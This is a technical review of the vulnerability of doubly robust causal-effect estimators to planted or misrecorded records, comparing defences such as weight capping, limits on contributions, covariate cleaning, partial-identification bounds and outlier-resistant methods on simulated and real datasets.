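The damage comes mainly from dividing by the propensity score. In the simulations where both models are right, a regression that includes treatment as a covariate would also be correct, and choosing 15 records from the same catalogue would move its treatment coefficient by only about 0.2, even with poor overlap. But that regression depends entirely on its outcome model, whereas AIPW can still be consistent when the outcome model is wrong if its propensity model is right.

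The planted records would be hard to detect from their covariates. With poor overlap, someone who is 1.7 standard deviations below average on the first covariate, 0.9 above on the second and 0.5 below on the third has a propensity score of about 0.01. None of these values is unusual, but a treated record with these covariates has a weight of about 100. If its outcome is at the 1st percentile, that record alone can lower the estimate by 0.14 before refitting, which is twice the typical error on clean data.

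Each planted record also has exactly the same covariates as a genuine one. Adding 15 such records could raise the variance of the covariates in any direction by at most about 7 percent, so the covariate filter described earlier would remove nothing. Checking for large weights would find some of the planted records, but it would also flag the few genuine people who received the treatment even though their covariates made it unlikely.

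Copying the single most damaging record many times works poorly for larger attacks. With moderate overlap and a budget of 0.5 percent, repeating one record lowered the estimate by 0.368, slightly more than the 0.352 from records with different covariates. At 5 percent, repetition lowered it by only 0.247, compared with 0.507 for different records. As copies accumulate, the refitted models adapt to them. At the larger budget, removing duplicates would therefore stop only the less effective attack.

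The AIPW estimate was also sensitive to added records in real data. In the smoking data, the estimated effect of quitting on weight was 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44. Adding 16 records to the existing 1,566 lowered the estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, depending on the adversary's aim. The lower estimate, 2.06 kg, is outside the original 95 percent interval. Adding 5 percent more records lowered the estimate to about 0.04 kg. These results are not evidence that anyone manipulated the survey.

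A benchmark with 4,802 real covariate records but simulated treatments and outcomes gave similar results. The median fall over ten versions was 0.415 with 1 percent of records added and 0.647 with 2 percent.

These results depend on the catalogue. An adversary who could invent new combinations of covariates, or alter and delete genuine records, would have more options than the one in the audit. But the adversary in the audit has seen all the data and knows exactly how the analyst will use them.

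### Capping the weights

The most direct defence is to cap the weight 1/ê(x) at M, and to cap the weights of untreated records in the same way. The next table shows the typical error when both models are correct and the adversary adds 2 percent of records.

| Overlap | No attack, no cap | Attack, no cap | Attack, weights capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| Moderate | 0.059 | 0.451 | 0.166 |
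| Poor | 0.070 | 1.369 | 0.225 |

Capping helped most when overlap was poor. Looser caps also helped there, with errors of 0.576 for a cap of 20, 0.390 for 10 and 0.266 for 5. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts usually keep propensity scores between 0.01 and 0.99 or between 0.05 and 0.95, which corresponds to caps of 100 and 20. These limits are therefore too loose to give much protection against this adversary.

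In the simulations with poor overlap, capping the weights at 3 reduced the error even on clean data, from 0.070 to 0.062, because it made the estimate less variable. But both models were right in those simulations, so they don't show the bias that capping can cause. Where the cap applies, the weight no longer equals 1/e(x), so the estimate is correct only if the outcome model is. In the hospital example, the right weight for treated mild cases is 5. If the outcome model ignores severity and the analyst caps the weights at 3, the estimate is 16.6 days instead of 15, even though the propensity model is right. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that limiting the propensity scores can undermine double robustness, and that the resulting bias remains as the sample grows.

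A cap also does little when the weights are already moderate. In the smoking data, a cap of 5 changed the original estimate only from 3.40 to 3.42 kg, and 16 added records could still lower it by 1.12 kg or raise it by 1.21 kg. Because a cap limits the weight but not the residual, an adversary with access to extreme outcomes could still shift the estimate by any amount. *Penalized Empirical Likelihood for Doubly Robust Causal Inference under Contamination* (2025) proposes a doubly robust estimator that limits the influence of extreme records on the outcome model.

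Another common adjustment is to divide the sum of the weighted residuals by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. The correction to the outcome model is then a weighted average of residuals, so it cannot exceed the largest residual, however large the weights are. But this hardly reduces the influence of the records in these attacks. With 1,500 records, adding one with a weight of 100 raises the sum of the weights from about 1,500 to 1,600, which reduces that record's influence by only about 6 percent.

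### Limiting each source

Organisations that pool data can also limit how many new records they accept from each contributor. The audit tested such limits on 40 simulated networks, each with eight sites, 20 contributors per site and ten existing records per contributor. The adversary could add up to 80 records to each network, or 5 percent of the existing total, unless a stricter limit applied.

| Limit on added records | Fall with fixed models | Fall after refitting | Largest share from one site |
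|---|---|---|---|
| One per covariate profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 37% |
| Also 32 in total | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20% |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% |
| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% |

The strictest limits cut the number of false records from as many as 80 to 32. This reduced the damage by 60 percent with fixed models, but by only 9 percent after refitting. The limits mainly make the attack harder to organise. Under the strictest ones, the adversary needs 32 contributors spread over all eight sites, and no single site or contributor can dominate the attack.

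The audit also provides a guaranteed upper limit on the movement after refitting, for models with a ridge penalty and capped weights. It equals the worst case for fixed models plus

(k/(n + k)) × L × B / λ,

where B is the strongest pull of any catalogue record on the model coefficients, λ measures how firmly the penalty and the data hold the coefficients in place, and L is the fastest rate at which a score can change with them. If an estimate is farther from a decision threshold than this limit, no permitted attack can change the decision.

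The guarantee held in all 750 simulated attacks that tested it, but it was far too loose to be useful. Even in the most favourable setting, the median limit was about 11,000 times the actual movement. The limit is so large because the formula combines the worst value of every quantity, and the ridge penalty of 0.01 used in the simulations can multiply the result by 100. The approximate calculation cannot certify that an estimate is safe, but an analyst can use it to choose between caps. Across 18 combinations of overlap and cap, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by actual error under attack.

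### Attacks on estimates of how a decision rule would perform

The same weakness appears in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different decision rule would have performed. A hospital might use it to compare a proposed rule for giving chemotherapy with past practice before trying it on patients. Doubly robust methods combine a model of future outcomes with weights that compare the probability of each past decision under the two rules. When treatment involves several decisions in a row, these weights are multiplied together, so small errors in the probabilities can accumulate.

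Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested five of these methods by slightly altering the covariates in existing records. Small changes to a few percent of the records caused large errors in several simulated medical and control tasks. The doubly robust method was generally among the most vulnerable, although the ranking varied between tasks. Lobo and colleagues suggest that using two models makes it more vulnerable, because altered covariates can distort both the predicted outcomes and the weights. Two simpler methods, which only average past results with normalised weights, were generally less affected.

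## What happens when confounders are recorded wrongly?

Double robustness allows one of the two models to be wrong, but both models assume that the covariates are recorded correctly. If a hospital records a confounder wrongly, both models can fit the recorded data perfectly while the estimated treatment effect is far from the truth.

### Two perfect models and a wrong answer

This example again has 1,000 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. The outcome is now whether a patient has complications. With or without treatment, every severe case has complications and no mild case does, so the true effect of treatment is zero.

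Of the 500 treated patients, 400 are severe cases, so 80 percent of the treated have complications, compared with 20 percent of the untreated. The unadjusted difference is 60 percentage points. Comparing patients of the same severity gives the correct difference, zero.

Suppose the hospital records the wrong severity for a random 10 percent of patients. Those recorded as severe then include 370 treated patients, of whom 360 really are severe, and 130 untreated patients, of whom 90 are. The complication rate is 0.97 for the treated patients and 0.69 for the untreated, a difference of 0.28. The difference is the same among patients recorded as mild, so the adjusted estimate is 0.28.

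Better models would not change this. With a single covariate that takes two values, the outcome model consists of four averages and the propensity model of two shares, 0.74 and 0.26, and both fit the recorded data exactly. AIPW adds weighted residuals to the outcome model's predictions, but these residuals average zero in every group, so it also gives 0.28. More records would only make that figure more precise. The error arises because unconfoundedness does not hold given recorded severity. Among patients recorded as severe, 31 percent of the untreated are really mild cases, compared with 3 percent of the treated, so the two groups are not comparable.

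An adversary who chooses which 100 records to falsify has more control over the result.

| Severity recorded wrongly for | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| A random 100 patients | 0.28 |
| 50 treated severe and 50 untreated mild patients | 0.33 |
| 50 treated mild and 50 untreated severe patients | −0.11 |

In the last row, recorded severity follows treatment more closely than real severity does. Of the 500 patients recorded as severe, 450 are treated, including 50 mild cases without complications. The other 50 are untreated and all have complications, so treatment appears to prevent complications. By combining the patterns in the last two rows, the adversary can produce any estimate between −0.11 and 0.33. Falsifying only untreated severe patients can push the estimate slightly lower, towards −0.12, but this leaves hardly any untreated patients among those recorded as severe,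 which an overlap check would reveal. Both patterns in the table keep the number of patients recorded as severe at 500, so checking the column's total would not detect them.

A hospital could cause a similar error for reasons unrelated to the estimate, such as justifying the treatment or the bill. If it records 50 of the treated mild patients as severe and records everything else correctly, the estimate is −0.06.

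### Cleaning covariates that overlap

To correct the estimate, an analyst needs information that the misrecorded column does not contain, which other covariates can sometimes supply. In *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data*, Agarwal and Singh (2021) assume that the true covariates are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying factors account for nearly all their variation. For example, disability, medical and unemployment benefits all partly reflect the same local conditions. In data on 722 American local labour markets, about five factors were enough to describe 13 covariates, and still enough when the number of covariates rose to 30.

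Their method has five steps:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. In one half, replace missing values with zeros, scale up the remaining values to compensate, and keep only the few combinations of covariates that vary most (the leading principal components).
3. Use least squares on the cleaned half to fit an outcome model and a set of balancing weights, which take the place of inverse propensity scores.
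4. Apply both to the other half in a doubly robust score.
5. Swap the halves and average the results.

Cleaning works because the true variation is concentrated in a few directions, while independent errors spread over all of them, so dropping the weaker directions removes most of the error and little of the signal. Predictions for the second half use coefficients from the first half, which respond only to the combinations kept in step 2, so most of the second half's error drops out without direct cleaning. Cleaning is less accurate than the final estimate needs to be, but the doubly robust score compensates because its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors.

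Agarwal and Singh simulated 100 records with 100 covariates, five underlying factors and a true effect of 2.2. OLS gave good estimates on the clean data, but the estimates became erratic after they added noise with 20 percent of the covariates' variance. Their new method gave average estimates close to 2.2 for noise levels from 20 to 100 percent, and about 95 percent of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. At 100 percent noise, the intervals were only about 10 percent longer. The method also performed well with up to half of the covariate values missing.

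They then reanalysed a 2013 study by David Autor and colleagues of how import competition affected American labour markets. After adding noise calibrated to the privacy rules of the 2020 census, they recovered the study's main results without losing precision. This is a favourable case for the method, because statistical agencies draw privacy noise at random.

### Using two measurements of each confounder

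Instead of relying on overlap between covariates, an analyst can measure each one more than once. A worker's earnings may appear in both a survey and a tax file, for example. Kim and Song (2026), in *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls*, show what goes wrong if the analyst simply averages the measurements. Their model is

y = θD + x′β + U and D = x′γ + V,

where D is the treatment, θ its effect, x the true confounders, and U and V are noise. Let Ω be the covariance matrix of the errors that remain in the averaged measurements. If the analyst knew the true β and γ and used them with those averages, the estimate of θ would be off by

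β′Ωγ / var(V).

Suppose there is one confounder, that its variance, β, γ and var(V) all equal one, and that the remaining error has variance 0.25. The bias is then 0.25. Fitting the two models to the averaged measurement instead reduces the bias to 0.17, but no amount of data removes it. With several confounders, the formula also includes correlations between their errors. If the outcome depends on one confounder and the treatment on another, correlated errors in the two can bias the estimate, and a correction that uses only the error variances removes none of this bias.

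Two measurements are enough to estimate Ω, because subtracting one from the other cancels the true value. If their errors are uncorrelated, half the difference has the same covariance matrix as the error in the average. Kim and Song subtract the resulting estimate of β′Ωγ from each record's score. This is equivalent to using one measurement to adjust the outcome and the other to adjust the treatment, then swapping them and averaging the two results. The errors in the two adjustments are then uncorrelated, so their product averages zero. The analyst must also correct the fitted β and γ for measurement error, which Kim and Song do with a modified LASSO.

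In a simulation with 1,000 records and 200 confounders, two methods that did not correct the score gave estimates centred more than three standard errors from the true effect. The method that corrected the score had a bias of about a fifth of its standard deviation, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 93.7 percent of the time.

The correction made little difference in a study of students at the California Institute of Technology who had valued the same lotteries twice, which gave repeated measurements of their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. The gap between men and women in choosing tournament pay was 13.41 percentage points with the correction and 13.29 without it. The valuations hardly predicted gender once the analysis accounted for performance and students' views of their own rank, so errors in them could have little effect on the estimated gap.

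The hospital example shows a larger benefit. If the hospital recorded severity twice, with independent random errors in 10 percent of patients each time, this approach would recover the true effect of zero in a large enough sample. Errors in a covariate coded 0 or 1 do not average zero given the true value. This is harmless if both recordings have the same error rates, because the analyst can then adjust for the expected recorded value, which still differs between severe and mild cases.

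### Which assumptions an adversary can break

Both methods require the recording errors to average zero for any values of the true confounders and to carry no information about the noise in the outcome. An adversary who can see the outcomes can violate this requirement by raising a covariate for patients who did badly and lowering it for those who did well.

Agarwal and Singh also assume that errors are independent between records, only weakly related within a record, and rarely very large. An adversary can make the rank-one change described earlier, which puts all the false variation in a single direction. If that variation is strong enough, the cleaning step keeps it as if it were a genuine factor. One planted record with enormous values can have the same effect. The low-rank assumption depends on the true data rather than the adversary, but it fails for a confounder that no other column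 resembles, such as severity in the hospital example, which is the only covariate.

The important assumption behind repeated measurements is that their errors are uncorrelated. A hospital that copies a false severity code from one database to another violates it completely. The two entries always agree, so the estimated error is zero and the method applies no correction, which leaves the estimate at 0.28 when the errors are random. An adversary who can alter only one database can still bias the result by making the errors depend on who received the treatment, but the two entries would then disagree, showing the analyst which records to check.

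### Bounds on the effect

An analyst without a believable correction can report a range of possible effects. In *Partial Identification with Noisy Covariates*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2022) assume that, within each treatment group, the distribution of the true confounders is within total variation distance γ of the recorded distribution. This holds if at most a share γ of each treatment group is misrecorded, and also under Huber contamination at rate γ. Their range runs from the smallest to the largest effect among all populations that satisfy this assumption and match the observed treatments and outcomes. It does not shrink to a point as the sample grows, because it reflects missing information rather than sampling error.

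For the hospital data with 10 percent random errors, a limit of γ = 0.1 allows any effect from −0.05 to 0.76. The range is wide because the limit applies only to the number of treated patients who are severe cases, so the missing severity values could be paired with the outcomes in almost any way. Guo and colleagues mention that an analyst can instead apply the limit to patients with the same treatment and outcome. This narrows the range to −0.05 to 0.44.

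That stricter limit is harder to justify when an adversary alters the records. In the attack that produced −0.11, the adversary altered only 10 percent of the records in each treatment group, but these included half of the treated patients without complications and half of the untreated patients with complications. The stricter limit would therefore hold only with γ = 0.5.

Guo and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data sets of 2,000 records, adding noise to the covariates at five levels. Ordinary adjustment gave 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true effect in 10 percent of trials at the lowest noise level and in none at the others. The bounds contained the true effect in 93 to 100 percent of trials when computed with an outcome model and in 85 to 95 percent when computed with inverse propensity weighting. On a benchmark with 22 covariates describing the words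 in emails, both versions of the bounds contained it in 90 to 100 percent of trials.

These tests favour the method because the limit γ came from the true covariates, which an analyst would not have. The printed formula for the outcome-model version also appears to be wrong. It averages the predicted outcomes under treatment over treated patients only, and the predicted outcomes without treatment over untreated patients only. For common models, this reproduces the unadjusted difference. A proper adjustment averages both sets of predictions over all patients.

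### Can a robust final step repair the damage?

Another idea is to fit the outcome and treatment models as usual and make only the last step resistant to outliers. *SHIFT* (Uehara, 2026) does this for treatments that vary in strength, such as a drug dose. It subtracts the predicted outcome and dose from the observed values, then estimates the dose-response curve from the residuals with the Welsch loss, which gives large residuals little weight.

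The paper's main tests corrupt only the outcomes, but a test in an appendix replaces the covariates in some records with noise that has five times the usual standard deviation. The measured errors hardly changed, although the appendix predicts that all the methods will get worse. It argues that the robust final step cannot correct for bad covariates, because they bias the residuals themselves.

| Corrupted part of the data | SHIFT | Same method without a robust final step |
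|---|---|---|
| Covariates, 10% of records | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| Covariates, 25% of records | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| Outcomes, 25% of records | 0.249 | 0.351 |

SHIFT's error on clean data was also about 0.10, probably because the simulation draws the dose independently of the covariates. The covariates affect the outcome but not the treatment, so they are not confounders, and failing to adjust for them makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Errors in a real confounder can bias the estimate. If the hospital replaced a random quarter of its severity values with coin tosses, half of the replaced values would still be right by chance, but the adjusted estimate would be 0.33 instead of zero.

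Uehara's theoretical argument is therefore still plausible, except that resistant methods can help when misrecorded patients can be identified from their outcomes. In the hospital example, comparing medians instead of means within each recorded group gives the correct effect of zero, because most patients in every group have the right severity recorded and severity alone determines the outcome. If the outcome is instead severity plus normal noise with a standard deviation of one, then with 10 percent random errors the medians differ by 0.27, almost as much as the means.

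### When both models are wrong

In the hospital example the recorded data no longer contain the information needed for a correct adjustment. A well-known simulation that Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer published in 2007 deals with a milder problem, in which the information is still there but in an awkward form. The task is to estimate a mean outcome of 210 when half of the outcomes are missing and the observed ones average about 200. Four independent normal covariates, z₁ to z₄, determine both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst sees only

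exp(z₁/2), z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10, (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³ and (z₂ + z₄ + 20)².

A linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model would both be correct with the original covariates, but both are wrong with the transformed ones. The original values can be recovered from the transformed ones, though, so sufficiently flexible models could still succeed with enough data. Replacing the covariates with their ranks would undo only the first transformation, because each of the others mixes two original covariates.

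Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, repeated this simulation 1,000 times with 1,000 records each. When at least one model used the right covariates, the doubly robust estimate was centred on the true value. When both used the transformed covariates, it was considerably more biased than either the outcome model alone or inverse propensity weighting alone, a result they call "double fragility".

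The doubly robust estimate equals the outcome model's estimate plus the weighting estimate, minus a correction. Their remedy limits the correction so that the result always lies between the two simpler estimates, which amounts to taking the middle of the three estimates. If one model is right, the doubly robust estimate and one of the simpler estimates both approach the truth as the sample grows, so the middle value does too. If both models are wrong, the error is never larger than that of the worse simpler estimate.

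In the earlier example of hospital stays, where both models were wrong and the true mean was 15 days, AIPW gave 3 days, the outcome model alone gave 18, and weighting alone gave 30. The median of the three estimates is 18, so using it instead of AIPW reduces the error from 12 days to 3. Testa and colleagues also provide confidence intervals based on simulated draws of the three estimates, but their proof that the intervals are valid assumes the models are right.

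Taking the middle of the three estimates protects against error only when they disagree. When the hospital records the wrong severity for a random 10 percent of patients, the outcome model, the weighting estimate and AIPW all give 0.28, so the middle value is also 0.28.

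## Can doubly robust estimators be made resistant to outlying records?

Several methods make doubly robust estimators resistant to extreme outcomes. They protect much less against false covariates, because most of them still divide by the propensity score.

### What makes a record influential

Adding a treated record with covariates x and outcome y to n others changes the AIPW estimate by about 1/n times

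(μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) − old estimate) + (1/ê(x)) × (y − μ̂₁(x)) + effect on the two fitted models.

The middle term is the residual multiplied by the inverse propensity. An adversary who falsifies covariates can make the inverse propensity arbitrarily large. In a logistic propensity model with intercept a and coefficients b, 1/ê(x) equals 1 + exp(−a − x′b), which grows exponentially as the covariates move in the direction that makes treatment rarer.

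The record also influences the fitted models. If the outcome model is fitted by OLS, the record's influence on the coefficients is proportional to x(y − μ̂₁(x)), which is unbounded in both x and y. Its influence on a logistic propensity model is proportional to x(1 − ê(x)), where only x is unbounded. The outcome therefore enters only through the residual, while the covariates enter every term. Capping the weights limits the inverse propensity, whereas the proposals in this section mostly limit the residual.

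### Giving improbable outcomes less weight

Harada and Fujisawa (2021), in *Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference*, discount outcomes that would be improbable under a bell curve. They estimate the mean outcome under treatment, μ, and the mean without treatment separately. Without an outcome model, μ solves

Σ (T_i/ê(x_i)) × h(y_i; μ)^γ × (y_i − μ) = 0.

Here h is a symmetric density centred at μ, usually a normal one, and γ controls the strength of the discount. At γ = 0 the solution is the ordinary inverse-propensity-weighted mean. If h is normal with standard deviation s, the discount is proportional to exp(−γ(y − μ)²/(2s²)), which has the same shape as the Welsch weight. With γ = 0.5, an outcome two standard deviations from μ gets 37 percent of the weight it would have at μ, and one five standard deviations away gets 0.2 percent.

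The doubly robust version replaces y − μ in AIPW with the discounted deviation, h(y; μ)^γ(y − μ). The outcome model must then predict the average of this discounted deviation at each x, which requires modeling the whole distribution of outcomes, not just their mean.

With this substitution, the estimator is no longer doubly robust when outliers are present. Suppose a share ε of outcomes are outliers at every x and the discount removes them. The average discounted deviation among treated people with covariates x is then 1 − ε times its clean value, but a correct outcome model still predicts the clean value. This mismatch generally causes bias unless the propensity model is also correct. Harada and Fujisawa fix this by multiplying the prediction by 1 − ε̂, where ε̂ estimates the corruption rate. In their simulations with 20 percent outliers, γ = 1 and a wrong propensity model, the true mean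 was 3, and the average estimate was 2.90 without the fix and 3.00 with it.

Each simulated sample had 100 records and two normally distributed covariates, and the outcome had a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulation replaced randomly chosen outcomes with outliers around 18 and left all the covariates correct. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over 10,000 samples when both models are right.

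| Estimator | Clean | 5% outliers | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 0.18 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 3.15 |
| Best doubly robust median | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Density-power, γ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 2.26 |
| Density-power, γ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Density-power, γ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

For this table, Harada and Fujisawa fitted the outcome model only to the clean outcomes, which an analyst could not identify in practice. The table's errors therefore exclude the damage that outliers do to the outcome model. In a separate test with Cauchy noise, they fitted that model to all the data with an outlier-resistant method. AIPW's typical error was 275, compared with 0.36 for density-power weighting at γ = 0.5.

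The discount does not change the inverse propensity weight. With γ = 0.5 and normal outcomes, the most damaging outcome is only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, because beyond that point the discount reduces a record's influence faster than distance increases it. Among 1,000 records, one planted record with this outcome moves the weighted mean by 0.003 standard deviations if its propensity score is 0.5, but by about 0.16 if its score is 0.01. The simulations also suggest that variable weights are harmful. With 20 percent outliers and γ = 1, the typical error fell from 0.51 to 0.24 when the propensity model wrongly omitted the covariate that mattered most for treatment, probably because the weights then varied much less.

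### Outliers in one group, and outcomes that are not symmetric

An adversary can still bias the estimate by choosing whose outcomes to falsify. In the earlier example of hospital stays, mild cases stay 10 days under treatment and severe cases 20, so the treated mean is 15. If the adversary changes the stays of a fifth of the treated severe cases to 1,000 days, AIPW gives 113 days. If the discount removes the false values completely and treats the others equally, the estimate is 14.4, because severe cases are underrepresented. This error remains even if both models are right, but it does not grow as the false values become more extreme. The repair with ε̂ does not remove it, because ε̂ is a single rate for everyone.

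Density-power weighting also assumes that the clean outcomes are symmetric around their mean, and medical costs are not. If costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000 and s equals their standard deviation, the estimate at γ = 0.5 is about $7,800 even though every record is correct. The median would be about $6,900. Both are too low because they limit the influence of genuinely expensive patients as if their records were errors.

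The problem is milder in the smoking data. Harada and Fujisawa replaced 10 percent of the weight changes with values around 100 kg and again left the covariates unchanged. Without outliers, the doubly robust estimate of the effect of quitting was 3.36 kg. With them, it averaged 2.99 kg but had a standard deviation of 1.81 kg. The repaired density-power estimate averaged 3.72 kg at γ = 0.05, 3.33 at 0.1, 3.21 at 0.2 and 2.93 at 0.5. The median-based methods gave about 2.6 kg, partly because they estimate a difference between medians rather than means.

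Harada and Fujisawa recommend the smallest γ at which the estimate becomes stable. Choosing γ this way still takes some judgement here, because the estimate keeps drifting downwards.

### Limited residuals and balanced covariates

*Penalized Empirical Likelihood for Doubly Robust Causal Inference under Contamination* limits the pull of outcomes on the outcome model instead. Its outcome coefficients solve Σ ψ(y_i − x_i′β)x_i = 0 within each treatment group, where ψ cuts off large residuals as in Huber regression. Its propensity model is a covariate-balancing one, which chooses its coefficients to make

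Σ (T_i/ê(x_i) − (1 − T_i)/(1 − ê(x_i))) f(x_i) = 0,

where f(x) contains the covariates and their squares. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups then have matching totals for each covariate and its square. A penalty sets many coefficients to zero, so the method can handle more covariates than records.

The simulations used 100 covariates and between 20 and 100 records, with Cauchy noise in 0, 10 or 20 percent of the outcomes and no corrupted covariates. The method had lower errors than AIPW and three other estimators at every contamination level. In a test that combined gene measurements from 72 leukaemia patients with simulated outcomes, its mean squared error was 0.0042, compared with 0.0158 for AIPW. The noise in those outcomes was normal, so this test shows how the method handles many covariates and few records, not outliers.

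The paper also states a theorem that one outlying outcome has only a limited influence on the estimate. This is not true of the estimator as written, because its term T_i y_i/ê(x_i) still uses the recorded outcome. In a sample of 100, raising the outcome of a treated patient with a propensity score of 0.5 by 1,000 raises that term's average by 20. This increase grows without limit as the outcome rises, and the outcome model cannot offset it because the outlier has only a limited effect on that model. The proof uses a different formula, the average difference between the two outcome models' predictions. That formula does limit the influence of outcomes, but it is not doubly robust because it leaves out the propensity score. The limit also grows with the size of the record's covariates.

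Corrupted covariates can also affect the estimate through the balancing condition. Suppose a covariate is standard normal in 100 clean records and an adversary adds a treated record with a value of 100. Every weight is at least 1, so the weighted sum of squared covariate values in the treated group is at least 10,000. With correct weights, the same sum in the untreated group would be about 100. Balancing the two sums exactly would therefore require untreated weights roughly 100 times too large.

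### Medians and the propensity model

Another way to limit the residual is to estimate a median. *Robust Doubly Protected Estimators for Quantiles with Missing Data* (Molina, Sued and colleagues, 2018) does this when some outcomes are missing. "Doubly protected" is another name for doubly robust, and the propensity score is now the probability of observing the outcome. For each value c, the method applies the AIPW formula to an indicator that is 1 if the outcome is at most c and 0 otherwise, so the residual never exceeds 1 in size. The result estimates the share of outcomes at or below c, and the median is the value of c at which that share reaches one half.

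An extreme outcome can still distort the regression that predicts these shares, so Molina and colleagues fit it by MM-estimation instead of OLS. They tested the change on samples of 100 records in which 10 percent were outliers. Unlike the tests above, this one altered covariates as well as outcomes. Every outlier had covariates (2, 0) and the same outcome, which they varied from −100 to 100. The table shows the largest typical error over those outcomes for two estimators that differ only in how they fit the regression. The clean outcomes had a standard deviation of 3.7.

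| Models | OLS | MM-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Only the propensity model right | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Only the outcome model right | 1.64 | 0.83 |
| Both wrong | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The false covariates in this test were fairly harmless. The point (2, 0) is not far from the clean data, and the probability of observing an outcome there is 0.55, so the correct weight is below 2. Other false covariates could have given the outliers much larger weights.

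Molina and colleagues warn that fitting the propensity model robustly as well would make extreme propensity scores more likely when the covariates contain outliers. Suppose a dataset has 100 clean records with one standard normal covariate and a true propensity score of 1/(1 + exp(−x)), plus a treated record at x = −10. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, flattens the fitted curve to accommodate the added record and gives it a weight of about 90. A robust fit that ignored the record would keep the correct curve and give it a weight of about 22,000. The robust fit is better for the other records, but it lets the outlier distort the estimate more unless the analyst also caps its weight or removes it.

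### A resistant final step

Uehara's SHIFT estimates dose-response curves without dividing by a propensity score. After its Welsch step, it refits the curve by least squares to the records that fit well.

The error depended heavily on the cut-off for fitting well. In one simulation, 25 percent of outcomes were outliers, concentrated in one range of doses. When the cut-off was based on the spread of the raw outcomes, the typical error was 1.03, because the outliers inflated the spread, which loosened the cut-off and readmitted them. Using the spread of the residuals after the Welsch step reduced the error to 0.33.

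Across five simulated designs with this level of outcome corruption, SHIFT's worst error was 0.325, slightly higher than the 0.276 of a similar method with Huber's loss. SHIFT has the advantage of also ranking records by how suspicious they are. On a scale where 1 means it flags all the outliers and nothing else, it scored about 0.96 when the outliers were distinct jumps, but only 0.68 to 0.71 when they came from a heavy-tailed distribution. Uehara also tried a simple doubly robust estimator. Its error was about 0.10 on clean data but rose sharply under contamination because its scores amplified the outliers.

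### Ranking the outcomes

Ranks can replace outcomes in a doubly robust estimator if the analyst estimates a different quantity, the Mann–Whitney effect. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person's outcome under treatment exceeds another randomly chosen person's outcome without it, with ties counting one half. In a randomised trial with n₁ treated and n₀ untreated people, the average rank of the treated equals (n₁ + 1)/2 plus n₀ times the estimated effect, so the analyst can estimate the effect from ranks alone.

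With observational data, an analyst can apply the AIPW idea to pairs of records. Let m(x_i, x_j) be a model of the probability that a treated person with covariates x_i has a higher outcome than an untreated person with covariates x_j. The score for a pair is

m(x_i, x_j) + [T_i(1 − T_j) / (ê(x_i)(1 − ê(x_j)))] × (1{y_i > y_j} − m(x_i, x_j)),

where 1{y_i > y_j} is 1 if the first outcome is higher, 0 if it is lower and one half for a tie. The estimate is the average over all ordered pairs. If the propensity model is right, the fraction in square brackets averages 1 at any covariates, and errors in m cancel. If m is right, the last bracket averages zero among the pairs that count, whatever the weights. So the estimate is doubly robust.

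The last bracket is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so changing an outcome from 100 to a million has no effect if it was already the highest. But the weight now contains two inverse propensities. Suppose an adversary adds one treated record to a dataset of 1,000, with a propensity score of 0.01. Its outcome exceeds every untreated outcome, although m gives it an even chance of exceeding each one. With the models held fixed, this record alone raises the estimated probability by about 0.05, for example from 0.50 to 0.55. The outcome need not be extreme, because the factor of 100 is the inverse propensity, which depends on the record's covariates.

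The new question can also have a different answer. Suppose every patient costs $1,000 without treatment, and treatment lowers the cost to $900 for 90 percent of patients and raises it to $11,000 for the rest. The probability that a treated patient costs more than an untreated one is 0.1, so treatment appears to save money, but it raises the average cost by $910.

### Ranks within groups of similar people

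Escanciano and Gazzei's estimator for ranks among people with the same covariates also uses a correction of the doubly robust kind. If R_c and R_p are a child's and a parent's income ranks within such a group, on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope of the child's rank on the parent's is

θ = 12 × (average of R_c R_p − 1/4).

The analyst must estimate both conditional income distributions to get these ranks, and errors in them bias the slope. The correction adds a term for each generation. For the child's income it is

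α_c(y, x) − (average of α_c at x),

where α_c(y, x) is the average, among families with covariates x, of the parent's rank if the child's income is at least y and zero otherwise. The parents' term has the same form with the roles exchanged.

The protection against wrong models is narrower than in AIPW. If the parents' income distribution and correction are right, the estimate is right as long as either the child's distribution or the child's correction is right. If both distributions are wrong, the slope has a bias of 12 times the average product of the errors in the two ranks, even when both corrections are right. Errors of 0.1 in both ranks, with the same sign within each family, would therefore bias the slope by 0.12.

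Escanciano and Gazzei's simulations with one wrong model agree with this result. They kept the parents' model correct and varied the child's. In their main simulations, boosted regression trees estimated the distributions from five covariates, and the correction reduced both bias and typical error. These experiments test the effect of wrong or imprecise models but not of false records.

This problem has no treatment, so there is no inverse propensity. If the incomes of parents and children are unrelated given the covariates, a family's corrected contribution simplifies to (R_c − 1/2)(R_p − 1/2), which is at most 1/4 in size. As long as the fitted distributions stay the same, one false record among 1,000 can then move the slope by only about 0.003, however extreme its incomes or covariates. Its covariates can do more harm by distorting the fitted distributions, which determine everyone's ranks.

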